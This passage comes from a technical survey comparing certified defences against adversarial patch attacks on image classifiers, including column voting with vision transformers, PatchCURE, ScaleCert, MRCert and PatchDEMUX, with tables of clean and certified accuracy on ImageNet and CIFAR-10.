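In most of these papers, a 2% patch is 32 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. Levine and Feizi used a 42-pixel patch in a 299-pixel image. The difference matters little, because both patches span about 14% of the image's width, and later papers list a certified accuracy of 14.0% for column voting where the original paper reported 13.9%.

Resolution matters more on CIFAR-10. *CertMask* enlarges the 32-pixel images to 224 pixels, so a 5-by-5 patch becomes a 35-by-35 patch with 190² = 36,100 possible positions instead of 784. In most of these positions, the patch's edges cut through original pixels, which gives the attacker slightly more freedom. Salman and colleagues also enlarge the images but certify against patches on the original grid. One column of their CIFAR-10 table is headed 4 × 4, but its figures for older defences match those that *PatchGuard*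 gives for 5-by-5 patches. Either the heading is wrong or the comparison favours the transformer.

Column voting's weakness against wide, short patches also applies on ImageNet. A strip 94 pixels wide and 10 pixels high covers less than 2% of the image but touches 112 of the 224 columns if each column is 19 pixels wide, so column voting can't certify any image against it.

PatchGuard's ImageNet figure comes from a model whose mask is sized for 2% patches, and that model certifies nothing against larger ones. A single ViT-B column voter certifies 43.8%, 38.3% and 34.3% of images against 1%, 2% and 3% patches. Zhou and colleagues (2025) note that masking defences are better than voting defences at certifying a single answer but usually require the patch size in advance.

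Pretraining particularly affects the CIFAR-10 column. Salman and colleagues start from networks already trained on ImageNet, because a vision transformer is hard to train on CIFAR-10 alone. BagCert and the interval-bound network of Chiang and colleagues were not pretrained. Baselines also differ on ImageNet, where an undefended ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 81.8% in Salman and colleagues' experiments and 84.8% in *CertMask*'s.

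The choice of training checkpoint can also change a defence's certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues stopped training early because they found that ResNets overfit to the visible columns. Their ResNet-50 column voter certified 18.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 14.0% in earlier papers. They credit early stopping with a gain of nearly 10%, but the table shows a gain of only 4.3 points. Early stopping may explain only part of that gain, because their network also started from pretrained weights.

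Figures for the same defence vary between papers. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists 13.7% for Clipped BagNet and 17.0% for column voting, instead of 7.1% and 14.0%. A gap of a few points between rows from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Run times vary too. Salman and colleagues found BagNet defences about five times as slow as an undefended ResNet-50, while Xiang and colleagues found BagNet only 1.5 times as slow.

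### Changing only the voter

Salman and colleagues avoided most of these problems by keeping Levine and Feizi's certificate and column width fixed and changing only the network that votes. They trained each network for 30 passes over ImageNet, with one randomly placed 19-pixel column visible per image. A 32-pixel patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 columns, so the correct class has to lead by more than 100 votes.

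They compared three vision transformers with ResNets of similar or larger size:

| Voter | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.6% | 19.8% | 39.8 |
| ViT-T | 5 million | 52.3% | 22.9% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 126 million | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
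| ViT-B | 86 million | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with ViT-S raised certified accuracy by 13.3 points, and the larger ViT-B added another 6.7. The gain was 10.2 points for the largest pair of models and 3.1 for the smallest. On CIFAR-10, ViT-S certified 63.8% of images and ResNet-50 certified 59.0%.

Salman and colleagues attribute the improvement to how transformers process images. The early layers of a convolutional network process small windows of the image, so they use most of their computation on blank pixels. A vision transformer turns each square of the image into a list of numbers called a token and can combine all the tokens in every layer, so it can use mainly the visible part from the first layer.

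The transformer can also skip every token whose square is completely hidden. ViT-B divides the image into 14 by 14 squares, and a 19-pixel column overlaps two or three columns of squares, so the network processes 28 or 42 tokens instead of 196, with almost no change in accuracy. Using only every tenth column reduces the time further, to 3.2 seconds per 1,024 images. That is about 3.4 times as long as ViT-B takes without a defence, and it still certifies 36.9%.

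Using wider columns at test time improved clean accuracy with almost no loss of certified accuracy. With 37-pixel columns, the same ViT-B reached 73.2% clean and 38.2% certified accuracy. The lead it needed rose from 100 to 136 votes, or from 45% to 61% of the total, but the votes also became more accurate. On CIFAR-10, wider columns had no such benefit, and certified accuracy fell steeply once they exceeded 4 pixels. Blocks would protect better against wide, short patches, but their certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 5 percentage points lower than that of columns.

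However, the fixed column width of 19 pixels favours the transformers. When Salman and colleagues trained and certified ResNet-50 with 37-pixel columns, its certified accuracy rose from 18% to 27%. ViT-S gained only 1.3 points at its best width. With a suitable width for each model, the transformer's advantage shrinks from 13 points to about 6.

### Network, training images or loss?

The ResNet-50 result also isolates the effect of the column width used in training. A network trained on 19-pixel columns and certified with 37-pixel columns reached 19.0%. Training on 37-pixel columns as well raised this to 27%. The architecture and the certificate were the same in both cases, so the gain of about eight points came from training on the column width used for certification.

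Other defences gained even more from training with masks, which added 11 to 13 points on ImageNet for PatchGuard and for PatchCleanser with a ResNet, and 55 points for PatchCleanser on traffic signs. Saxena and colleagues found that without this training, PatchCleanser was slightly less accurate on attacked signs than no defence (74.6% compared with 76.6%), because the network misclassified the masked signs.

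Changes to the loss formula have had smaller measured effects. Logit annealing, for example, usually added one to three points in Lipschitz networks. BagCert's margin loss still lacks a controlled test. Someone who wants to certify more images would probably do better to start with a stronger network and suitable training images, then tune the loss.

The vote lead still matters. Salman and colleagues' certificate and BagCert's loss both depend on it, and the transformer helps because it produces larger leads, even with a loss that considers one column at a time. A margin loss over all 224 columns could improve the result further, but each training image would then require 224 runs, or about 22 if the loss used every tenth column.

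### Trading speed for accuracy

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the entire network on every masked copy of the image. PatchCURE runs the first part of the network once, on the unmasked image, and applies the masks to the resulting features, so only the rest of the network runs for each mask.

Masking features instead of pixels is safe only if the patch can't affect all the features. In an ordinary transformer it can, because every token exchanges information with every other. Xiang and colleagues therefore restrict the first part of ViT-B so that tokens exchange information only within small groups. The patch then affects only the groups it overlaps, a mask can hide all of those groups, and the two-round proof works as before.

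Group size involves the same trade-off as BagCert's receptive field. A group of 2 by 2 tokens covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 32-pixel patch can affect at most 4 of 49 groups. If each group is instead a strip two tokens wide across the whole image, the patch can affect 2 of 7. Each strip contains more of the object, but the mask must hide 29% of the features instead of 8%.

Xiang and colleagues control the speed mainly by choosing how many attention layers go in the first part. If it has none, PatchCURE is identical to PatchCleanser, with the same accuracy and computation. If it has all 12 of ViT-B's attention layers, only an averaging step and a final weighted sum remain for each mask, and the defence runs at about the speed of an undefended network. Choosing a number in between trades speed for accuracy.

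Xiang and colleagues report that their fastest versions certified over 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier fast defences. PatchGuard certified 26.0%, so these versions certified over 44%, about twice BagCert's figure. BagCert needs only one pass, but that speed is no longer a reason to accept its lower accuracy on ImageNet.

Column voting with transformers takes more than ten times as long as an undefended transformer when it uses all 224 columns, but not in Salman and colleagues' version, which uses every tenth column.

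### Certifying an alarm instead of an answer

Some defences have only a detection certificate, which guarantees that, for any allowed patch, the defence either returns the right answer or raises an alarm. The defences in the table above have to return the right answer, which is harder to guarantee, so the two kinds of certified accuracy aren't directly comparable.

ScaleCert certifies detection. Han and colleagues observed that adversarial patches tend to produce a tight cluster of very large values in a network's first layers. For each image, ScaleCert keeps the largest values in an early layer, such as the top 20%, and sets the others to zero. It then masks the parts of the image that feed into the remaining values, one window at a time, and checks whether the prediction changes. An image has a certificate if the network classifies it correctly under every mask.

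As in Minority Reports, the network classifies the image correctly once a mask covers the patch, so a wrong answer on the unmasked image always triggers the alarm. This proof doesn't rely on the observation about clusters.

Ignoring most of the early values also reduces the number of masks. Han and colleagues count about 36,000 classifications per image for Minority Reports with a mask at every position, and fewer than 100 for ScaleCert. With 2% patches on ImageNet, ScaleCert certified 55.4% of images, with a clean accuracy of 58.5%. PatchGuard++, an earlier detection defence, certified 33.9%. The ResNet-50 with pruned features was right on about 74% of images by itself, so ScaleCert's low clean accuracy comes mostly from the defence. Many of the images lost this way are probably false alarms.

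ScaleCert's 55.4% is lower than PatchCleanser's 62.1%, even though ScaleCert offers a weaker guarantee. However, ScaleCert uses a ResNet-50, while PatchCleanser's best result uses a transformer. With the same masks and network, Minority Reports certified about 12 points more than PatchCleanser, so guaranteeing only an alarm can considerably increase the certified share.

An alarm is useful only if a fallback, such as a human or a second sensor, can take over. Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that detection defences often trigger this fallback, so researchers need to measure false alarms as well. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) measures them when evaluating a new detection certificate, using the same 32-pixel patches on ImageNet.

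### When the image already contains a patch

A deployed classifier may receive an image that already contains a patch, so its operator needs a certificate for the incoming image, not just for the clean original.

A voting defence can issue such certificates if the clean image's lead is more than 4*N*, where *N* is the number of votes a patch can reach. The patch lowers the lead by at most 2*N*, and the patched image still needs a lead of more than 2*N* to get its own certificate. For 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, 4*N* is 200 of the 224 votes.

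A margin loss suits this requirement. For BagCert with a receptive field of 7 and 5-by-5 patches, 4*N* is 484 of 1,024 votes, and training with *M* = 0.5 rewards leads up to 512. An image whose total lead is large enough to certify it against 10-by-10 patches would still be certified against a 5-by-5 patch after the attacker had applied one.

Masking defences fail here because any patch that fools the network also breaks the agreement among the masked copies that the certificate needs. Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to solve this by using more masks. For an incoming image, it proceeds as follows:

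1. If the network gives the same answer without masks and under every pair of masks, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose answer stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is one, return its answer.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose answer stays the same when any two more are added, and return that answer.
4. If all this fails, return the network's original answer.

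An answer from step 1 is certified if it also stays the same under every set of three masks. An answer from step 2 is certified if the answer under some mask stays the same when any three more masks are added.

Suppose the network correctly classifies a clean stop sign under every set of four masks, and an attacker then adds a patch that changes the output to "yield". One mask covers the patch. With this mask and any three others in place, the image is the same as the clean sign under the same four masks, so the network outputs "stop". The defence returns "stop" in step 2 and can certify it. No mask can support "yield" in step 2, because adding the mask that covers the patch changes the output to "stop".

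Zhou and colleagues call a clean image round-trip certified if the defence is sure to certify it both before and after any allowed attack. They compared MRCert on ImageNet with PatchCURE and with CrossCert's voting defence:

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
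| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Against the customary 32-pixel patch, fewer than one image in six has the full guarantee. Four of PatchCleanser's default masks, which each cover 8% of the image, would hide about a third of it if they didn't overlap. MRCert's advantage over voting is also small at this patch size, except in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MRCert and voting have nearly equal round-trip certified accuracy, at 28.2% and 28.6%.

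Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network got every image wrong. MRCert returned the right answer for 49.0% of the images and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE was right on 62.2% but could not certify any. The better-known figure of 35.1% is for 16-pixel patches and counts only images where the patch had fooled the network.

The certificate guarantees that the defence will return the same answer as it does for the clean image, but that answer may be wrong. An attacker could look for an object that the classifier already mislabels, and the defence might then certify the mistake. Clean accuracy therefore matters more after deployment, and MRCert's ten-point lead over voting is an advantage there. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is similar to PatchCleanser but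 too slow for a moving car.

### Images with several labels

All the defences so far assume that each image has one correct class. A street scene may contain a person, a bicycle and a dog, and a patch could remove one of these labels or add a false one. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defence to each.

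The result is a count of certified labels instead of a single yes or no per image. Let *TP* be the number of present classes with a certificate, *FN* the number of present classes without one, and *FP* the number of absent classes without one. Then

certified precision = *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*) and certified recall = *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*).

Precision is the share of reported labels that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that the classifier reports. Suppose the street scene has certificates for "person" and "bicycle" but not for "dog", and two absent classes, "cat" and "horse", also lack certificates. The certified precision is then 2/4 = 50% and the certified recall is 2/3 = 67%, and no allowed patch can push either one lower for this image.

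These bounds can be too pessimistic because they assume the attacker can cause every possible error at once. If only a patch in the top left corner can remove "dog", and only one in the bottom right can add "cat", a single patch can't do both. Jacob and colleagues therefore add a certificate that tracks where each label is vulnerable.

These results use PatchCleanser as the underlying defence and are measured in average precision, which summarises precision over different levels of recall. On MS-COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, average precision was 91.1% without a defence, 85.3% with the defence on clean images and 44.9% certified. On PASCAL VOC, a similar but older benchmark, the figures were 96.1%, 92.6% and 56.0%. The extra labels add little to the running time, because one run of the network on a masked copy produces the yes-or-no predictions for every class.
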